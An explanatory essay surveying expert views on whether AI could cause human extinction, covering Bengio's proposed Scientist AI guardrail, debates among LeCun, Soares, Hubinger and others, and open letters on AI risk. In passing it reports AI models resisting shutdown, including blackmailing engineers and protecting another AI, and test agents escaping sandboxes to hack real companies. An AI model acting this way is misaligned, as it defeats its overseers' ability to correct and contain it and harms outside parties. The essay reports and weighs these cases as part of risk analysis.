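For a long time, an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations, which gives humanity some protection. Bengio expects this protection to disappear eventually because AI "might not even need human beings anymore" to act in the physical world, as he says in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). He calls the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and adds that an attack that shut down a banking system would already be very serious.

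Some evidence supports the early parts of this story. Goldman mentions a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. In other experiments, models disobeyed instructions to protect another AI from shutdown. Bengio thinks the models learned this behavior from people, since it is hard to see what a model gains by saving another one. His argument isn't conclusive, because another AI could be a useful ally.

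Sceptics object that models in such tests are playing a role or have misunderstood the task. They may be right about particular experiments, but an agent that plays a villain on a real computer network can still do real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company. Nobody has observed one system going through the whole sequence, from an unwanted goal to a lasting escape. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody has proved such scenarios impossible, but that doesn't show they are likely.

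### How Scientist AI would work

In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to build what he calls Scientist AI, which is meant to understand the world without wanting anything. He would like it to treat every question the way a climate model forecasts a flood, with no preference about whether the flood happens. He described the design to 80,000 Hours in some detail.

Engineers start with much the same text that companies use today, but they label most of it as things that somebody said, which may or may not be true. They label a much smaller part as verified facts, such as computer-checked proofs and the recorded outputs of programs. The system learns from these facts how a statement about the world differs from a report of someone's words.

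The system then learns to explain the data. If it reads a thousand posts claiming that the Earth is flat, it has to give a probability that the Earth really is flat, and look for whatever best accounts for the posts. "The Earth is flat" would explain them, but it fits badly with everything else in the data. "Some people hold this false belief" fits much better. Statisticians call this kind of reasoning Bayesian, and its basic rule is:

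P(explanation | data) ∝ P(data | explanation) × P(explanation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An explanation is more probable if it makes the data more likely, and simpler explanations start with a higher probability. Once the system has learned to weigh explanations this way, a user can ask whether a statement is in fact true and get the probability that it is, along with a measure of the system's confidence in that probability.

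Under Bengio's proposal, engineers must never reward the system for what happens after it answers. He wants to avoid a problem with earlier proposals for question-answering AI, in which a system rewarded for correct predictions could do better by making the world easier to predict, for example by causing everyone's death. He would therefore train the system only to explain past data.

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If voters trust the system, its prediction that a candidate will win could lead to her election. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist, or withholding an answer that would improperly influence events.

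The first practical use would be as a guardrail, a check on somebody else's AI agent. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks it if

P(harm | action) > threshold

Bengio says that society should decide how high a probability of harm to allow for each action, and that this threshold should depend on the kind of harm. The threshold would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If it were 0.01%, an agent that took 10,000 actions a day, each with a risk just under the limit, would cause harm about once a day on average.

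Companies want agents, however, and Bengio's longer-term plan is to build one from the same system. It would estimate which action is most likely to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule. A separately trained agent might learn to find the guardrail's mistakes, just as people find wordings that trick a chatbot. Bengio would therefore train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit cases where the guardrail is uncertain.

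He says he can prove that such a system has a vanishingly small chance of achieving any difficult and harmful goal of its own accord. The proof holds only if engineers train the system under certain conditions, and it doesn't cover people who deliberately use the system for harm or remove the guardrail.

### Doubts about feasibility and timing

Goldman reports that Bengio admits few people who work on catastrophic AI risk share his optimism. One problem is that nobody has built a full-scale Scientist AI. The mathematical guarantee applies only if developers train the system from scratch, which costs billions of dollars for a model as capable as the best existing ones. LawZero can more easily retrain an existing model as a Scientist AI, but the guarantee would not apply. Bengio thinks the result would probably be safe anyway, and hopes to show this with experiments.

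With those experiments, his team wants to show that a model becomes more honest without becoming less capable, but it has found that most freely available models score lower after almost any retraining. He suspects that their developers trained them too closely on the standard tests. A lower score could therefore mean that Scientist AI training damages the model, or only that the original score was too high.

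Another doubt is whether a system can learn what truth means from mathematics and programs and then apply it to politics or human motives, where there are few verified facts. Wiblin thought it might generalise well or fail completely. Bengio answered that it would fail safely, by reporting high uncertainty. But a guardrail that often reports high uncertainty will block many harmless actions, and a company racing its competitors may well switch it off.

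Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than today's models, because understanding causes should help it in unfamiliar situations. When Wiblin asked why companies weren't rushing to build one, Bengio said that they were absorbed in short-term competition and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. Both may be true, but outsiders can't give much weight to his proof until they have read it.

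Wiblin also presented the case for working on existing methods instead. If the risk of disaster is 50% and simple repairs could reduce it to 10%, the repairs would remove 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect new design could then remove only the remaining 10. Bengio replied that the world should do both. This is reasonable as long as the two don't compete for the same few researchers. If the repairs did leave a 10% risk, somebody would still need a way to remove it.

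Time may be the biggest problem. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that LawZero's initial $30 million would pay for about 18 months of basic research, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend tens of billions a year. In September 2026 Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (US$216 million), about seven times as much as its initial funding. Bengio says that should be enough for a convincing demonstration but not for a full-scale model. He expects a small guardrail fairly soon, and says that the safe agent "might take more years than months".

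### Optimism and alarm in the same year

Bengio's optimism rose because he had turned a general intuition about Scientist AI into precise mathematics. He told Goldman in January 2026 that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals within a reasonable number of years. He gives no probabilities, so it is unclear whether "a big margin" means the risk fell from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 1%. Even a 1% risk would be unacceptable by his own rule.

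The warnings from Bengio that circulated in May predate his announcement of optimism. Fortune ran them in an article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, and other outlets reported it as a renewed warning. The quotations came from a Wall Street Journal interview of October 2025, and Fortune had published the original version of the article on 1 October 2025. The headline also put extinction "within 10 years", but in the text Bengio makes the much weaker claim that there will be "major risks" in five to ten years, possibly sooner.

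His newer warnings are real, though. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, he told the news agency AFP that there was a reason companies were saying "that we're losing control", and that people like him had expected this for a long time. On 24 November, CBS News quoted another warning in its headline, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

These statements are compatible with his optimism, because he is alarmed about the design that companies are using and hopeful about a different one.

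Bengio has also become more worried that a small group controlling very powerful AI could watch everyone, shape public opinion and set up a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. He told 80,000 Hours that this is now probably more likely than a loss of control, because he can see a technical way to prevent loss of control. Scientist AI would not solve the problem of dictatorship, and a reliable AI might even be more useful to a dictator. He would like a group of countries to develop advanced AI together, under a treaty that forbids them to use it to dominate others. Wiblin objected that the group might oppress everybody else, or that one member might seize control of the AI. Bengio agreed that there was no guarantee, but thought ten governments watching each other would be safer than one.

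## Where do other leading researchers stand, and why do they disagree?

News stories usually present Hinton and Bengio as the alarmed voices, but some people in this debate think they are too calm. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the most likely outcome is that every human dies. Yann LeCun thinks the danger is close to zero. Soares and LeCun disagree about several separate claims about how AI will develop and behave, and many researchers accept some of these claims and reject others.

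### The range of opinion

LeCun said in October 2026 that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). A French article, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), puts his probability of an existential catastrophe near zero, without specifying a time period.

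Andrew Ng, another prominent machine-learning researcher, was less dismissive. In June 2023, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He did not give a probability or a time frame. He also said he felt a duty to keep an open mind because he respected Hinton and Bengio, and that he would talk to people who thought the risk was real.

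Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said the same month that AI posed no existential risk in the foreseeable future. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do "anytime soon". But he found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the companies disconcerting and plausible, as Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports.

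Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) reprints his less noticed follow-up, in which he called the risk from present models low. He is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. Showing that today's chatbots are harmless therefore doesn't address his concern.

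Hubinger's number was soon attributed to other people, with different dates. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* describes Coxon as warning of a 10% chance by the end of the decade, which seems to combine Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline.

The central claim of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, is that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. He and Soares argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes Yudkowsky as "once an artificial intelligence researcher", but neither he nor Soares is a machine-learning researcher in the sense that LeCun or Ng is. Soares means the forecast literally, and told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he was talking about "the last human drawing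 the last breath".

| Person | Field | Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Machine learning | 2026 | Existential catastrophe | Not stated | Close to zero |
| Andrew Ng | Machine learning | 2023 | Extinction | Not stated | No number; couldn't see how it would happen |
| Melanie Mitchell | Computer science | 2023 | Existential threat | "Foreseeable future" | None |
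| Gary Marcus | Cognitive science | 2026 | Extinction | By 2030 | No number; thinks the warning exaggerated |
| Dario Amodei | Machine learning, head of Anthropic | 2026 | "Very dark" scenarios | Not stated | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI safety, at Anthropic | 2026 | All humans die | A decade | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano | Machine learning and AI safety | 2023 | Most humans die | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
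| Nate Soares | AI safety theory | 2026 | All humans die | Not stated | The most likely outcome |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI safety theory | 2025 | All humans die | After somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods | Treated as the expected result |

Amodei's figure comes from the French article, and "very dark" could cover a good deal that falls short of extinction.

Profession explains only part of this range. Soares and Yudkowsky, the two people who most expect everyone to die, are not machine-learning researchers, but machine-learning researchers also differ widely, from LeCun's near zero to Christiano's 20%.

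### The Munk debate

In June 2023, at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. *Munk AI debate*, a blog post from that year, describes how the two sides talked past each other. It agrees with Bengio and Tegmark but criticizes all four speakers fairly harshly.

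The main exchange was about whether a danger that people will probably deal with still counts as a threat. LeCun suggested that there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that somebody would solve it. LeCun and Bengio could therefore have expected the same future and still voted on opposite sides of the motion. The blogger compares this to fires in cities. A visitor could truthfully say that fires rarely spread across a city now, but the fire chief has to treat that as a serious danger because her work prevents it.

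Mitchell rejected the risk itself, and in both her opening and closing statements she said that even discussing it was a dangerous distraction from problems AI was already causing, such as misinformation and bias. This argument holds only if the risk is very small. Discussing extinction wastes attention if the chance of it is one in a billion, but if the chance is 10%, bias is not the more urgent problem. Ng quoted a similar complaint from the linguist Emily Bender, which has the same flaw.

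The debaters also kept making forecasts, although the motion mentioned no date or particular kind of AI. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in five to 20 years, and saw the progress of language models as good evidence for this. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in the same period, but through his own line of research rather than language models. Mitchell thought language models would hit fundamental limits and that LeCun's approach would fail too.

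Three of the four shared a forecast of five to 20 years from 2023, which means 2028 to 2043, so it isn't due yet. Later evidence counts against the doubts about language models. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, signed a letter saying that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now work "at the level of the top human mathematicians" in many parts of the subject. In 2023, neither LeCun nor Mitchell had talked as though language models were three years from that level. LeCun also relied on engineers keeping AI under control, which they failed to do in July 2026.

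### Are language models the road to superintelligence?

LeCun still says that making language models bigger won't produce human-level intelligence. "There's absolutely no way in hell," he says in a clip shared in September 2026. He thinks language models have no real understanding of the world and no common sense, and that researchers will need a new design built around "world models", which represent how the world behaves. His company, AMI Labs, gives him a commercial interest in this view, but he held it before he founded the company.

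The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more broadly that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can't know more than observation and experiment have revealed. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually surpass people. He adds that Pinker has doubted each next step since 2019.

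Alexander is right that people can tell one system is more intelligent than another without a perfect definition of intelligence. But his reply doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments. An AI designing a new disease would still have to find out what works in living bodies, and some of that takes time however clever the AI is. This is a good argument against instant omniscience, but a system could be dangerous without it.

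The Royal Society letter calls it "highly likely" that the models are comparably strong in fields other than mathematics, such as cybersecurity and the development of biological agents. Mathematicians are well placed to judge the models' mathematics, but less so their ability in these other fields. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid, so developers can train a model on millions of mathematical problems with clear right answers. Biology offers far fewer such problems. LeCun can also argue that proving theorems doesn't test whether a model understands what happens when somebody drops a cup. It is now harder for him to argue that current models are hopeless at long chains of logical reasoning, though the French article still lists that among the reasons he may be right.

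Even if he is right about language models, that also wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Hubinger's fear requires only that today's systems become good enough at AI research to help find whatever replaces them. If world models turn out to be what is missing, language models could help people build them sooner.

A reader commenting on *Munk AI debate* points out that a modest chance of superhuman AI arriving within 20 years, say 5%, is enough to justify concern, while dismissing the concern on grounds of timing requires near certainty that it won't arrive. The blogger, who also thinks language models are a dead end, doubts that anyone should be 99% sure of what the whole field of AI won't achieve in 30 years, since 30 years earlier the kind of neural networks now in use were an obscure specialty.

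### Would an AI want power?

LeCun is also unworried because he thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* reports his view that people have this desire because of biological evolution, and that AI systems will have the specific objectives engineers give them, with guardrails built into their structure.

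The first half of this is hard to dispute, and most people who worry about AI accept it. They rely on Hinton and Bengio's argument that power is useful for almost any goal. The standard illustration, which appears in Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no malice towards people, but they are an obstacle to its goal because they need the same resources and might switch it off.

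Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on the second half. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises their claim that engineers "grow" neural networks rather than design them, and so can't inspect a network's plans. Like Bengio, they expect training to produce goals that nobody chose, especially once a system can rewrite itself. The AI that LeCun describes, with exactly the objectives its makers chose, is one he hopes to build. He believes he knows in outline how to make a human-level AI obedient. The blog post *Munk AI debate* says his method would produce an AI that pursued its own interests, and gives this as the biggest single reason for disagreeing with him.

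If the blogger is right, another of LeCun's arguments also fails. LeCun expects good people with powerful AI to stop bad people with powerful AI, but that only works if somebody has a powerful AI that does what it is told.

The blogger suspects that Mitchell's objection conflates two meanings of "common sense". It is common sense that mice are smaller than elephants, and also that you shouldn't murder your friend and take his belongings. Like some sociopaths, a system could be excellent at the first kind and know all about the second without being moved by it. So a machine clever enough to be dangerous wouldn't necessarily be too sensible to do harm.

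People could also lose control to AI that has no drive for power. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI's risks to society, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. "We are handing over more and more power to it," he said. LeCun's point about evolution doesn't address this risk, though what Krueger describes leads more naturally to disempowerment than to extinction.

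### The agents that got out

Several times in 2026, AI agents being tested reached real computer systems outside the test. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also hacked some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

LeCun told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blames the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained the agents, and considers such incidents "totally preventable". The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) similarly argues that the humans in charge encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight without panic.

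Coxon draws the opposite lesson. He told New York's city council on 5 October that developers don't know how to stop models from setting their own goals, and that a similar incident with a much more powerful AI is likely (Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)).

These two readings disagree less than their tone suggests. If LeCun is right that the agents were only carrying out an ordinary task, then they broke into another company because it helped, without any wish to dominate anybody. This is what the paperclip story predicts. But LeCun is right that a better sandbox might have stopped them, and one case of bad containment doesn't show that containment is impossible.

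Neither reading shows that AI would cause human extinction. The agents broke into computers, but nothing suggests that hurting people was one of their goals or that they could have survived a determined effort to remove them. But their limits in July are weak evidence of what a much more capable system could do.

### Safety one step at a time

LeCun expects AI to become safe gradually, as aircraft did. Engineers built aircraft, some crashed, investigators worked out why, and the next ones were better. LeCun thinks it is a mistake to demand a full theory of safety before the technology exists.

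This is a strong argument for most of what AI does. Nobody could have written a good safety manual for jet airliners in 1900, and researchers today probably can't write one for superintelligence. Companies also learn from failures. OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July, has since decided not to release its newest model because of safety concerns, as Singal mentions.

But the method works only if people survive each failure, notice it, and can find its cause, and if the next model is similar enough for the lesson to apply. Aviation meets all of these conditions. The worst crashes kill several hundred people and leave a wreck and a flight recorder, and next year's aircraft is much like this year's.

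AI met the first condition in July but only just met the second, since the victim had to tell the company responsible. The third is difficult because engineers can read an agent's messages but not most of what goes on inside the network. Coxon complained to the council that the industry tends to move fast, break things and repair them later, which he thinks is fine for a photo-sharing app. Hubinger wrote that his company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

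LeCun and Amodei disagree most sharply about the last condition. LeCun expects AI to reach the intelligence of a rat, then a dog, and eventually a human, which would give engineers years of practice on systems they could manage. Amodei thinks the rise could be fast and perhaps sudden. The comparison with aircraft holds up fairly well if LeCun is right about the speed, even if he is wrong about nearly everything else. But if AI systems start to improve each other quickly, engineers might have to move straight to much more powerful systems, with everyone exposed to the consequences of a failure.

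### How would it kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. He isn't a machine-learning researcher, but he has looked more carefully than most of them at whether AI could kill everyone. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes how he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

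In their judgement, an AI couldn't kill everyone with nuclear weapons, though the attack would be a catastrophe on a scale nobody has seen. The world has about 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everybody or to irradiate all the farmland. Even if the AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was another matter. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. With today's population of about 8.3 billion:

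survivors = 8.3 billion × (1 − lethality)

To get the number of survivors down to 5,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity, and it would have to reach every island and research station first. But Vermeer's team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality close to 100%, and simple multiplication shows why a combination is so much worse. If three diseases each kill 99% of those they infect, and surviving one gives no protection against the others, the proportion who survive all three is

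0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or about 8,300 people. These are invented numbers, and they assume that all three diseases reach everybody, which is the hard part.

The RAND team decided that pandemics were a plausible extinction threat. Their report said that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", though anyone trying to carry one out would face significant constraints. The Los Angeles Times commentary adds that the researchers thought the threats probably should be ruled out, which is a stronger conclusion than Vermeer's own article supports. Vermeer has since grown more scornful of the forecasts, and in 2026 he called predictions of extinction "prophecies" that depend on "critical untestable assumptions".

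Some people who expect extinction have described how it could happen. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a smarter AI could trick somebody into making and releasing a virus, since researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares suggested that an AI with an automated laboratory might not need a person. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts it would be that easy. He compared making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one piece in the wrong order makes the whole thing collapse. Marcus similarly complains that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they expect the catastrophe to originate.

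Xing's objection is good evidence that a lethal virus would be hard to make now. It is weaker evidence that making one would be hard for an AI system that could run thousands of experiments and learn from each failure, though such a system would need equipment, materials and a lot of time to work unnoticed.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the argument. She says a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who had themselves been accused of helping to destroy the world, made a similar criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares. They thought the pair's book lacked the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect.

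One common answer is that you can predict a result without predicting how it will happen. Someone who has never played tennis can be sure of losing to the Wimbledon champion without knowing a single shot in advance. We can be confident about tennis because thousands of beginners have lost to good players. No one has ever seen a superintelligence act, and beyond a fairly low level, extra intelligence may not make it any easier to kill every human on Earth.

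Both sides use analogies about aliens. The blogger asks readers to imagine that astronomers can see a fleet of alien ships coming closer every year, and argues that it would be silly to call the danger negligible even though nobody could produce a tested model of it. AI as Normal Technology asks readers to imagine being told that there is an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, and expects them to ask for evidence. The analogies differ only in whether anybody has seen the ships. People who find the progress in mathematics and the July attack frightening think that evidence of the danger is already visible, while people who see only clever text generators and a badly made sandbox disagree.

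Vermeer's work is a serious problem for the view that losing control of AI would obviously lead to extinction. It is much less of a problem for people who fear disempowerment, because an AI wouldn't have to track down the last few thousand survivors to run the world.

### Who gains from the warnings?

Some skeptics think talk of extinction benefits AI companies. In 2023, Ng cited an article in *The Atlantic* that called AI doom "a decoy". He argued that regulators who spend their time on far-fetched dangers, such as AI launching nuclear weapons by itself, aren't writing rules on privacy, transparency or monopolies that would cost technology companies money. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) argued that the story of AI destroying humanity comes from the industry itself.

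LeCun thinks frightened governments will restrict open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and so hand the market to a few large firms. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that he worries more about big companies shaping the rules than about extinction. But he also told Forlini that executives saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". These claims are compatible if the warnings put off customers but sway regulators, though a company would be taking a big risk by betting that the second effect is larger.

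Coxon wrote that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. According to the Los Angeles Times commentary, a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus for investors mentioned "existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence that the fear is sincere, because companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

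The mathematicians are better witnesses because most of them have no commercial interest in AI. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) wrote that mathematicians could see "independently, and very clearly" that people should worry about the speed of development. Terence Tao, who hosted the post on his blog, supported the letter but was ineligible to sign it because he had worked with AI companies. The letter had almost 200 signatories by the time Times Higher Education reported on it. The mathematicians can independently judge how capable the models are, but they have no special knowledge of whether a capable model would act against people.

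LeCun has also accused many people in AI safety of having "an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long been preoccupied with the dangers of AI. But LeCun has a company to promote too, and even if Anthropic did profit from talking about extinction, that would not change the probability of extinction.

### Gowers works through the arguments

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, came to the subject of AI risk late and somewhat unwillingly, having always worried more about climate change. Then Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and announced straight afterwards that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He asked Gowers to advise his new institute, and Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Gowers was not an expert and didn't share Tsimerman's level of concern.

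Gowers admits he had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he would conclude. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he wasn't sure how he could look at his young grandson without making a big effort to prevent it. Such fear can keep people from believing the risk is high. It probably affects more people, and gets less attention, than the reasons doubters often suggest for belief in doom, which are that it is exciting or that people's friends believe in it.

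He sorts the arguments into layers. The first contains the objections that occur to almost everyone at the start, the second the standard replies, the third the replies to those, and so on. He says that until recently his own objections all came from the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never published, and he suspects this was partly because he had nothing to offer that Yudkowsky hadn't heard many times.

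His main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. A fairly simple reply is that a system can pursue a result without wanting anything, as a satnav does when it finds a new route to the same address every time the driver misses a turning. The danger would come from a system that pursued some result as persistently and far more ably, whatever it did or didn't feel. But a satnav never tries to stop the driver from switching it off, and someone has to explain why a more capable system would. The argument about useful subgoals is an attempt at that explanation.

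LeCun's remark about evolution and Ng's puzzlement in 2023 belong in the first layer, at least in the short form newspapers quote. So does the claim that a smarter thing always ends up in charge. Vermeer's study and the question of how suddenly AI will improve belong in deeper layers, where disagreement is much harder to resolve.

Gowers read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and thought it better than he had expected, but he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He does think the subject deserves the effort. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million:

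0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million

This is correct if he means a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If the mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure would be 830,000. That is still large, but nobody knows how to tell whether a new institute has changed the risk by either amount.

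## What have researchers put their names to jointly?

Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several large AI companies have signed public warnings about AI, sometimes the same ones. None of the open letters gives a probability of catastrophe. People who draft such letters tend to leave out anything that would deter people from signing, so a signature is good evidence that someone accepts the wording but much weaker evidence of how worried they are.

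### Six months without bigger models

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). The letter's signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs wouldn't do so quickly.

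The signatories claimed that AI could pose "profound risks to society and humanity". The main text doesn't contain the word "extinction". It comes closest in a question about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which follows questions about propaganda and jobs. Someone could have signed out of concern about any of these. The first footnote cites both Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a paper by the linguist Emily Bender. Andrew Ng quoted Bender's complaint about talk of extinction that year.

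The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to spend the six-month pause writing safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That was very little time, given that Bengio still thinks a safe agent may be years away. The signatories also pointed out that society had held back other technologies, such as human cloning, though companies had far less money at stake in cloning than in AI.

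Bengio's institute, Mila, confirmed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that he had signed. Elon Musk and Apple's Steve Wozniak also signed, and the letter eventually had 31,810 signatories. Hinton didn't sign, but he still worked at Google and didn't want to criticise it publicly while he was there, so his absence is little evidence of what he thought about the risk.

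The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers didn't want to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products, and that their answers might not reflect the signatories' views. No leading lab paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. He had signed a request for the whole industry to pause, so he was free to compete when it didn't.

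### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

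To sign honestly, a person has to believe that the risk is big enough to deserve serious effort and that effort could reduce it, but they could put the chance of extinction this century at 0.5% or at 50%. The sentence also doesn't specify whether the danger comes from misuse or loss of control, or how much money a "global priority" should get. It contains no request to stop building AI, so Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could all sign it and continue developing AI.

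The two comparisons, nuclear war and pandemics, are dangers that people create or make worse. A pandemic often begins when a virus passes from an animal to a person, but farming, travel, laboratory safety and public health all affect how likely an outbreak is and how far it spreads. The drafters didn't mention volcanic eruptions or asteroid impacts, whose frequency doesn't depend on what people do. A human-made risk can rise quickly if people behave more recklessly, and a long period without a disaster is then weak evidence about the next decade.

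But a signatory could think a pandemic is far more likely than an AI catastrophe and still want governments to work on both, since "alongside" needn't mean "equal to".

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, compared AI risk to both pandemics and nuclear war. He said that the public hadn't been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The nuclear comparison is a little optimistic, because governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after seeing what they had done to two cities, and there has been no comparable demonstration of the danger from AI.

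DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that Hinton and Bengio signed the statement but Yann LeCun didn't. Executives from Google and Microsoft signed, but none from Meta, LeCun's employer, did. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the climate scientist Alan Robock, and Chinese researchers such as Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng. LeCun's refusal is consistent with his other statements about extinction, but it is hard to know whether less outspoken researchers who didn't sign disagreed with the statement, disliked its wording or never saw it.

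A year later, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made a longer case in the journal *Science*, warning that more capable and autonomous AI might soon bring large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control. Their 22 co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Co-authoring a paper is a bigger commitment than signing a one-sentence statement, because co-authors take responsibility for the argument as well as the conclusion.

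### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, goes much further than the institute's earlier call for a six-month pause. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Extinction appears only in an introductory note, last in a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete.

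The consensus that the first condition requires could take decades, because LeCun already thinks engineers can make advanced AI safe, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks present methods would kill everyone. The signatories don't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

Somebody would also have to decide which projects to prohibit. The introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), has "most" instead. An AI that was superhuman at science, hacking and persuasion but hopeless at a few other things might meet only the press release's definition, and it could still be very dangerous.

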